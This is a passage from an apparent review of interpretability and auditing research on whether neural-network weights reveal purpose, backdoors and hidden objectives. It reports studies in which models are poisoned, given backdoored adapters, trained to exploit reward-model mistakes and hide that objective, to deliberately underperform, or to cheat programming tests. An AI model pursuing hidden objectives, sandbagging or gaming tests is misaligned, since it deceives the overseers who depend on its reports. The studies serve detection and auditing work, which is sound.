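A plausible explanation of a network may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them inside a network, more than one could fit.

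This is a serious problem for an audit, because two auditors could reach different conclusions about a network's purpose and both support them with experiments. The auditors have exactly the same weights, so the symmetries that let different weights compute the same function can't explain their disagreement.

Bushnaq and colleagues' main defence is to require that a circuit's output survive the removal of the model's other parts. For the princess sentence, they found a circuit of only six parts that gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. The probability rose to 0.969 when they removed the other parts by random amounts, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search chose which of those parts to leave in place. Under the same kind of test, the circuit of 150 parts still gave "her" a probability of 0.443.

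The six parts are therefore enough to produce the answer, but they don't explain how the full model produces it. Among other things, they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much existing research on circuits has this problem, because researchers rarely test their explanations against adversarial removals.

This test can eliminate many false explanations, but it doesn't always leave just one. In the loan network, an auditor could split the first part into two halves, one that sends income − debt + 0.3 × postcode to unit 1 and one that sends its negative to unit 2. For any applicant, at least one of those units outputs 0, so the auditor can remove the half that feeds it. The undivided version describes a single comparison that every decision uses, while the split version describes separate mechanisms for applicants above and below the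 threshold. Both versions add up to the same weights, need at most one of these parts per applicant, and pass the removal test.

VPD would favour the second decomposition because it penalises parts that many inputs need. This preference is reasonable, but it comes from the method's definition of simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that they have chosen the best one. They also don't know how strict the removal test should be. A test that is too weak lets false explanations pass, while one that is too strict can reject good explanations because of rare interference from parts that hardly matter.

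The removal test also doesn't show what a part means, so a decomposition can be faithful to the weights even if its labels are wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label the parts automatically, and some labels missed important patterns. For example, two parts tend to be active just after the first piece of text in a sequence, but their labels did not include position.

### Local functions and goals

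Almost everything these studies recovered is a class of words, a piece of syntax, a fact or a tendency in the model's predictions. The default to "his" comes closest to something an audit might report, but it is a predictive bias rather than a goal the model pursues.

This is partly because of the models researchers have studied. A model with 67 million weights that has learned only to predict text may have no other goal to find. The way a study describes weights also limits what it can discover. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's Python functions rarely used text beyond two or three neighbouring pieces, and could not even express whether a phrase refers to a person. If a weight contributed to a goal of deceiving users, their method would probably have classed it as uninterpretable. They also note that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes.

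Neurons in larger models can represent richer concepts. Cammarata mentions one for the *Titanic* and another for Donald Trump. But Chalmers's distinction between concepts and attitudes implies that an auditor who finds a neuron for a politician still does not know whether the model has that politician's victory as a goal.

Some evidence suggests that neurons can help with questions closer to intent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, and the differences helped an auditor find the behaviours. Fine-tuning had mostly given existing neurons new uses, which suggests that a list of what each neuron does could be a useful starting point. But the comparison requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model, and a planted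 behaviour may be easier to find than a goal that developed during ordinary training.

All of these methods also depend to some extent on running the model. VPD estimates a part's importance from inputs, and researchers usually describe a neuron from the texts that activate it. If no applicant in the loan data had a postcode score of 5, the data would give VPD no evidence that the part feeding unit 3 is important. The weights would still contain the rule, but a decomposition based on that data could miss it, just as an ordinary test would.

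Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses on its long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including investigations of why models have misbehaved. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which researchers study by examining its activations.

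## What language models can read from raw weights

Parameter decomposition and neuron labelling both depend on purpose-built tools. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much simpler method. The four MIT researchers printed a small network's weights as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, what the network did. They reported that Astra could often tell, and that it could also repair networks and write new ones.

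If language models can do this in general, it matters much less that people cannot read billions of weights. There is also less reason to assume that weights leave out what a network's inputs and outputs stand for.

### The MIT experiments

The simplest experiment used four networks, each with 17,253 weights, that had learned to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Willison (2026) confirmed in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that the prompts were identical except for the weights. Astra was told to answer in one reply without tools, and it named all four games.

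The other experiments gave Astra different amounts of help. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted them by what Astra could use:

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
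| Repair a network that fails to drive a car over a ramp | 171,664 | Raw weights and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three games | 20,486 | The games' rules and code | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Name a text model's training language and find the parts that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of practice games | Beat a trained network of the same size |
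| Pick the flatterer from two language models | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 |
| Pick the flatterer again | 270 million | Python and the models' attention patterns on chosen texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems | Test score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Only the first three tasks involved reading raw numbers without code, and all three used small networks. Honnibal complains that the post's summary conflates these tasks with the maths result, which Astra obtained using a completely different technique.

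The failure to identify the flattering model matters most for an alignment audit, because flattery is the only trait in the table that resembles an unintended objective. Astra succeeded only after it could see the models process text. It then chose correctly between two models three times out of three, but *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that guessing would do as well one time in eight.

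Maier thinks the search for copying parts in the text models is the best evidence of reading. Astra's list matched the parts the researchers had measured in all three models, with no false positives. Astra found them with a method that human researchers had already published. Maier also praises the MIT team for releasing every prompt, reply and piece of code, which let others check the work within days.

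The maths result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of reading weights than it seems. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space, and Astra's edit mostly stopped the loops. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs.

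In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the same task to another language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which got a similar gain by changing different weights. Claude left the internal direction alone and adjusted the final output step, including the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The maths score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the editor has found the fault's only location.

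### What a heatmap shows

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a skilled person could have done all of this. In the game experiment, each input to the network corresponds to one square of the grid and one kind of object, and the prompt labels the kinds: "agent", "moving objects" and so on. Three lines of Python are enough to calculate how strongly the network responds to each input:

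nᵢ = √(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to unit j in the first layer. Plotting these values on the grid gives a heatmap. In the Breakout network, the agent's squares form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and in the Pac-Man network they form a maze. The first layer has 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, so most of the weights Astra had to read were the ones used to make these heatmaps.

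The same formula can also be applied to the loan network with the third hidden unit, ReLU(postcode − 4). Income and debt both get √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, and the postcode gets √(0.3² + 0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.09. An auditor would learn that the postcode matters nearly as much as income, but not that every applicant with a postcode score of 5 gets a loan. Because the formula squares the weights, it can't show whether a high postcode score helps or hurts.

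Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute started testing the MIT claims the day after the post appeared. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains what produces the heatmap. If an object never appears on some square during training, the weights from that input keep their small starting values, so the heatmap is close to a record of where each kind of object appeared. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the heatmap, because the sum is the same in any order.

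Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each array, which destroys the picture, both models did no better than chance, so they had been reading the weights rather than guessing popular games.

Astra worked this out without running any code, and the skill may not be specific to neural networks. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra a text file of the colour values in a small picture that didn't indicate the picture's width. Astra correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

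The ability is also recent. In the Turing Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right.

Single successes can be misleading, though. Willison reported that Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, had correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. Goworek and colleagues found that it was right in 50 of 132 attempts at the four games, which is better than its 17 of 116 on shuffled weights but too inaccurate to rely on. Another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

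### Three new games

A reader who recognises Pac-Man's maze can fill in the rules from memory. To see what Astra could read without that help, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiment:

- In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes. The player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action, and has to avoid the bad moles.
- In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, which fires at it from the bottom row.
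- In the third, the player is stuck on the middle row and fires at targets above and below by pressing up or down. A missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player.

Astra recovered the layout of each network in all three attempts. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game each time. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

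The language model mostly failed to identify how the games worked. It said that the player collected a mole by stepping on it and avoided the hitting action. It described the asteroid's route almost perfectly but never mentioned that the spaceship was firing, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

The exception was one attempt at the shooting game. Astra noticed that the player never left the middle row even though "up" and "down" had strong weights, and inferred that those actions must do something other than move. It called the game a shooting gallery, with 64% confidence. This is real reasoning about what a network does, but it happened in only one of three attempts. In the other two, Astra mistook the targets for things to catch.

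These mistakes would matter in an audit because a network that seeks moles and one that avoids them could both respond strongly to the same nine squares. An auditor who had only the layout could get the objective backwards.

### Reading a network back into code

Language models do much better with networks that a language model wrote. Goworek and colleagues first repeated the writing experiment, in which Astra gets a game's rules and source code and writes a complete set of weights. Its three Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT post. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that the researchers invented, so it wasn't recalling a network it had seen.

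They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra the game's rules and Astra's Breakout network, and asked each to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

The two models also gave the same account of how the network works. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Neither model found any connection to the bricks. Breaking bricks is the point of the game and would probably appear in a specification. This network only moves the paddle to reach the ball, so its weights were a better guide to its behavior than the rules of the game.

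But this success probably depends on how the network was made. Astra had designed a short program and turned it into weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many are so large that the units act as on/off switches. A network that learns Breakout by reinforcement learning uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are smaller than about 0.08. Nobody in the study recovered a program from a network like that.

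Writing weights also worked badly when there was no obvious program to write. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits got 49.6% right on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit got 82.0%, and ordinary training got 96.7%. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, tried a similar task with Claude Fable 5.2 and found that the model used hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

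### Poisoned models and malicious adapters

The MIT team had suggested that language models might find hidden problems in a network without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of language models with 190 million weights each. In each pair, one model had learned to produce gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared in its input. The researchers told Astra that one of the two was poisoned and asked which. Astra could open the weight files but couldn't run code.

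They also trained four adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. One harmless adapter made the model talk as if to a child, and the other made it gloomy. One malicious adapter made it always lie, and the other made it run a scam. In a harder version, Astra had to choose between a harmless adapter and one with a backdoor that inserted malicious links or refused all requests. The table's last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by tossing a coin.

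| What Astra had to pick out | Correct answers | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | 73% |

The first result is solid and the third is fairly good, although its 32 trials reused the same four adapters. The other two are consistent with guessing. Astra never found a trigger or described what any of the malicious models did.

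Astra gave a wrong explanation even when it got a perfect score. It reported that some reserved symbols, which rarely appear in ordinary text, had trained weights in the poisoned model but seemed untouched in the clean one, and it identified these symbols as the trigger. The gibberish included symbols from the model's whole vocabulary, so the traces probably came from the gibberish rather than the keyword. An auditor who relied on Astra would have correctly rejected the poisoned model but misinformed people about its trigger.

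The fine-tuned model was harder because it differed from the clean model only by small changes spread over all its weights. Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and concluded, also wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop early.

All these tests were easier than a real audit in one respect. Astra had two models to compare and knew that one of them was bad, whereas an auditor may have only one model and not know whether anything is wrong with it.

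Kundu's repeat of the flattery test went better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the flattering model in all 6 attempts, two for each of three pairs of models. It could analyse the weights with Python but couldn't run the models, and it had their vocabulary, which connects the weights to words. This is the most encouraging result so far for reading something like an objective from weights, although Claude only had to choose between two models and knew what kind of difference to look for.

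### Familiar datasets and wrong meanings

When a language model identifies a network's purpose, it may be reading it from the weights or recalling something similar. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* separates the two by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers without saying what the images showed. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights, and Claude had no tools.

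Claude was good at arithmetic on particular layers. It worked out that some networks had stopped training after about three steps. One clue was a stored statistic that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so about 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains after three steps. Weights sometimes contain information about the length of training that is missing from the function the network computes.

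Claude was much worse at saying what the images were. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, four vehicles and six animals. Claude found that the weights into the output layer split the outputs into these two groups, and it named the collection correctly. The researcher then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were in different positions. Claude found the groups in their new positions but still named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly, and described a car, a ship and a truck as four-legged animals.

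In another session, Claude explained the difficulty itself: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

When a network had been trained on less famous images, Claude usually guessed a famous dataset. It mistook Japanese characters for ordinary digits and photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10. One network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude was 70% confident that the network had learned to recognise animals. Claude found a unit that responded to dark green and favoured one output, and it labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was trees.

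Claude succeeded mostly on the first and last layers of the network. It reported reading these closely and only sampling the middle. In the satellite network, it estimated some effects from 10 to 18 of the 78 units in a late layer. These are Claude's own accounts of what it did, and most tests ran only once. Following every weight may also be infeasible for any reader without a calculator.

Kundu found the same pattern with more attempts: Claude could find a mechanism without knowing what kind of text it worked on. The test used three small text models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Claude said "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was wrong about two of the three models. In the same 15 attempts, its answers always included the part of the model that Kundu had measured copying earlier text.

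Claude did not always fall back on a familiar answer. Kundu included ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised all of them as such. It also named three of four Atari games, in 14 of 20 attempts, from networks whose inputs were 128 unlabelled bytes of the console's memory. Claude had a different kind of outside help here, because other researchers had published lists of what many of those bytes mean in each game.

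### When the weights change and the function does not

A reader that identifies what a network does from its weights should give the same answer after someone swaps or rescales the network's hidden units without changing its outputs. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* applies this test to small networks that each represent one of six shapes.

Some simple readers failed badly. One, trained on summary statistics of the weights such as their averages and extremes, named 96.7% of the shapes correctly. After the researchers reordered the units and rescaled each by a factor between 1/16 and 16, its accuracy fell to 24.2%, not much better than guessing, because it had learned the typical sizes of the weights and not the shapes. Rescaling every unit to a standard size first fixed this, giving 97.5% accuracy whether or not the researchers had altered the units.

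The language models lost much less accuracy. The researchers asked Astra and another OpenAI model, Sol, about each of 60 shapes three times per version. Astra's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1%, and Sol's from 86.7% to 79.4%.

Part of the difference between the answers is noise. When Astra read the same weights twice, its answers disagreed 13.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% when one reading used the changed weights. A statistical test of whether the change affected the overall pattern of answers was inconclusive for both models. The drops in accuracy suggest that the models depend a little on irrelevant details of the weights, but the experiment was too small to measure how much.

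An auditor who compares only accuracy figures can also miss this dependence. In a larger test with 10,000 images, one trained reader changed 7.3% of its answers after a harmless change to the weights, but its accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 57.6%.

Running the networks worked best. A reader that calculated each network's output at 81 points named every shape correctly, whichever version of the weights it used.

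A follow-up with handwritten digits helps explain why. The researchers gave a reader the hidden units' activations at a grid of points, the weights leaving those units and the final bias, which together are enough to calculate each network's output. It got 38.7% right. When they did the multiplication and addition for it and supplied the outputs, accuracy rose to 81.5%, so the reader hadn't learned to use the information it already had.

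### Where the meaning comes from

These experiments mostly support the premise that a network's weights don't specify what its inputs and outputs stand for. Their names came instead from labels in the prompt, a vocabulary, a published list of memory addresses, or the reader's memory of famous datasets.

Weights alone can sometimes reveal what a network's inputs represent, however. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout translation without telling the models anything about the game, both models still worked out that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid, and Claude Opus 5.5 also identified the ball and the paddle. Few things other than a paddle slide along the bottom of a grid to meet a moving object. If a network's task is complicated enough, its weights may have only a few plausible interpretations, and a reader who knows a lot about the world can sometimes find the right one. The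 loan network's original six weights are too simple for that, since they could equally well belong to a shop's network.

Better language models will probably trace the middle layers more carefully and make fewer mistakes like "frog", but auditors will still need to know where a network's inputs come from. If the bank mislabelled the postcode input as "years at current address", a perfect reader of the weights would get every number right and still wrongly report that the network slightly favours people who have not moved recently. An auditor could discover the mistake only by checking what data the bank feeds into that input.

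## Finding faults and hidden objectives with and without the weights

A language model that can identify which game a network plays may still be a poor auditor. An auditor needs to know whether anything is wrong with a model, and whether reading its weights reveals more than testing it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 planted faults or objectives in models and measured how often auditors with different kinds of access found them.

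### Training a language model to read weights

Kabra and colleagues trained a language model, which they call a weight oracle, to read other networks' weights. It is based on Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 3 billion weights, and the transformers it reads have only about 2,000.

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. Kabra and colleagues put the target's weights into the same form. They cut each array into rows, and a small trained layer turns each row of 8 or 16 numbers into a list of 2,048, the length Qwen uses for a token. They add a label naming the array the row came from. In the loan network, the row (1, −1, 0.3) would become one token, labelled as part of the hidden layer. A question in English, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", follows the weights.

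The researchers first checked whether Qwen could calculate with weights in this form. It learned to multiply an array by a list of numbers, but when it had to work through a whole block of the target at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, a score a reader could get by ignoring the block's weights. When ordinary code handled the steps between multiplications, Qwen predicted the outputs of unseen targets with 99% accuracy.

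For auditing, the researchers trained the oracle on about 4,400 targets, many of which had harmless faults such as dead neurons or random noise. None had a backdoor, which is a sensible restriction because real auditors rarely have examples of the backdoor they are looking for. The researchers then tested the oracle on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors, asking it 13 questions about each and combining its answers into a suspicion score.

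They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The oracle scored 0.93 on one standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. A hand-built detector based on weight statistics did slightly better than the oracle on the type that suited it best, but no better than guessing on two others. The oracle scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on each of the four types, so it is the safer choice for an auditor who does not know what kind of backdoor to expect.

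The oracle would still produce many false alarms. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If an auditor screened 1,000 models, 10 of which had a backdoor, the oracle would flag about 9 of those 10 and 198 of the 990 clean ones. Fewer than one in 20 flagged models would have a backdoor.

The oracle does not need a clean model for comparison, unlike Astra in the poisoned-model tests of Goworek and colleagues. But it mostly answers questions about how large or unevenly distributed the weights are, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects "statistical correlates" of backdoors and not their mechanism. When they started from the version of Qwen that had learned to calculate a target's outputs, the AUROC for the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73. That training helped with one type of backdoor and hurt with the other three.

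A statistical trace of this kind does not describe a network's purpose. A detector that looks for large weights might flag the harmlessly rescaled loan network, which has weights of 10 and −10. It might also flag the network that gives a loan to everyone with a postcode score of 5, because that rule has an outgoing weight of 10. The auditor would see similar warnings for the harmless network and the faulty one, with nothing about postcodes in either.

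### Radiotherapy networks with planted faults

An auditor who also has a specification can ask a more precise question. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 a clinical protocol and the weights of networks that screen radiotherapy requests. Each network reads eight numbers from a request and decides whether to send it to automated planning or refer it to a physicist. The protocol has four rules for when to refer, one of which applies when the requested limit on spinal cord dose is unachievable for that patient.

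Most of the planted faults came from training data in which one rule was never broken without another. If every request that broke the jaw rule also broke the maximum-dose rule, a network could ignore the jaw rule and still give the correct answer on every training example. CoinRun agents learned to go right for much the same reason. Other networks had a hidden trigger or a spinal cord threshold that was off by 3 grays (the unit of radiation dose).

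The main networks had 433 weights, and Claude had no tools. For comparison, Claude also tested some of the networks without seeing their weights. It could choose up to 150 requests and see the network's score for each.

| Planted fault | Found from the weights | Found by testing, without the weights | Found by a simple weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four rules ignored | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
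| Spinal cord threshold wrong by 3 grays | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude did get information from the weights. When it had only the protocol, in all three attempts it ranked the jaw rule as most likely to fail and predicted the wrong kind of error. But a network that ignores a rule tends to have small weights on that rule's inputs, so averaging those weights identified the ignored rule as well as Claude did. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because the researchers chose their statistics knowing which kinds of fault they had planted.

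Testing was also faster, taking Claude two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights could take tens of minutes. Because the protocol is simple enough to write as code, the researchers could run about 400,000 requests through all 21 networks in 0.4 seconds. The number of errors separated every faulty network from every healthy one.

Claude had more trouble with healthy networks. It cleared two of the five without being forced to answer, and a third only after running out of time, calling that verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider these results more important than the detection rate, since a hospital needs an auditor that can approve a sound model. Backdoors that no efficient test can elicit are also theoretically possible, so failing to find a trigger does not prove that there is none.

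The weights were more useful for repairs. Claude repaired all 16 networks whose faults it found, changing a median of three weights, and 14 of the repairs broke no correct decisions. Retraining also worked, but it changed nearly every weight, which would make the repair much harder for a physicist to check. Some of Claude's repairs used such large weights that they failed in 16-bit arithmetic, which engineers often use to run networks quickly. In most of those cases, the network sent every request to automated planning, including those it should have referred.

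Claude needed the protocol throughout. The weights can show that a network ignores the jaw rule, but that is a fault only because the protocol includes the rule.

### Calculation or access to weights?

Claude may have struggled because the weights were hard to interpret, or because it had to do all the arithmetic without a calculator. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, distinguished between these explanations. They trained networks to predict whether simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month. Some networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

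The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. Astra passed if the formula included the planted relationship with the right sign and at least half its strength. In the first condition, the prompt contained the weights and Astra had no tools. In the second, Astra had a calculator that held the weights and could run the network. In the third, the calculator could run the network on any patients Astra invented, but Astra could not see the weights. The table shows how often Astra recovered the relationship, with a dash for combinations the researchers did not test.

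| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Access to the weights made no measurable difference once Astra had a calculator. Astra raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Without tools, Astra said that it could not do the calculations it had planned for the larger networks. It instead worked out how the network behaved near one typical patient and assumed the same pattern held for all patients.

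In a test closer to a real audit, Liu and Yang then trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network's estimated odds of death for these women were about a fifth of those from a network trained on complete records. Astra had to find the affected group without being told that it existed.

| What the auditor had | Found the group | False alarms on an unbiased network |
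|---|---|---|
| Astra, weights in the prompt, one-sentence instruction | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Astra, weights in the prompt, fuller instruction | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Astra, calculator with weights, fuller instruction | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Astra, calculator with predictions only, fuller instruction | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Script that searches the predictions, no language model | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The three failures in the top row were refusals. Astra correctly objected that nobody can say whether a group's predicted risk is distorted without a reference to compare it with, which is the usual problem of auditing without a specification. The fuller instruction was to choose the most defensible reference and continue. With the calculator, Astra invented a balanced population of patients and looked for groups whose risk differed from what would be expected from their separate characteristics.

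The script took less than a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. The people who wrote it knew what form the bias took when they designed its search, while Astra designed its own search. Liu and Yang conclude that the useful ability is automated experimentation. If they are right, a hospital could audit a company's model without the company disclosing the weights.

These networks are small, though, with at most 20 inputs. The affected women were about 4% of patients, so an auditor testing patients at random would meet one about every 25 tests. The argument for reading weights is strongest for much rarer faults, and neither clinical study shows that weight reading finds them. Nusrat and Nusrat's hidden trigger was the closest to a rare fault, and Claude found it in only one of three networks by either method.

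### Anthropic's auditing game

A missing rule is a simpler fault than a hidden objective. In March 2025, Anthropic reported a game in which one team of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and four others tried to find it.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that grades answers in place of a person. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught Claude that reward models really make them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. At first it readily admitted this, so the researchers also trained it to keep the objective secret.

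The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Their access varied, and three of them also received a sample of the training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others.

The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The successful teams found a small set of documents about the supposed mistakes of reward models. They could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model for everything it had learned about them. Before that, they had found several clues. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the beginning of its answer, the model sometimes continued with text revealing that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

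The fastest team succeeded with one researcher working for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations, until one led to the crucial documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well, so the team's success is weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it first seemed.

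Interpretability did better on the harder question of why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for similar text only finds more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about the mistakes of reward models, and turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear.

So activations connected a strange behaviour to its cause and the training data provided a readable account of the objective, but no team won by reading the weights. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that real training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that in a later game, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on what tasks, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

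### Fifty-six models with secrets

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 test models from Sheshadri and colleagues, solves this by using an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways. They trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

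The investigator worked on each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, from many prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
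| Auditor starts the model's answer, with a helper model writing many examples | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the investigator did no better with the same three techniques than with ordinary chat.

One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed it in ordinary chat, and no tool that used activations helped. When the test models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour. With this method, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

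Tools that used activations helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing. These tools raised the average success rate for that group from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. For models trained on demonstrations with the stronger protection, no tool improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary chat.

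Even good evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder showed the investigator features about programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that finding the right hypothesis is harder than checking it.

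Some failures may also come from the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench*. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

*AuditBench* did not test whether weights help, since none of its tools takes them apart as parameter decomposition does.

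### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can subtract one set of weights from the other. Any hidden objective introduced by fine-tuning must come from that difference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies this idea to *AuditBench*. The paper keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight array and reports that the behavioural changes are concentrated in those directions.

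Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to turn such differences into plain English. They trained an adapter A that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe its own fine-tuning. They needed many fine-tuned models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a question q and a known correct answer y. Training adjusts A to reduce

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(Mᵢ + A, qᵢ, yᵢ)

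where the loss measures how badly the model with the adapter predicts the correct answer.

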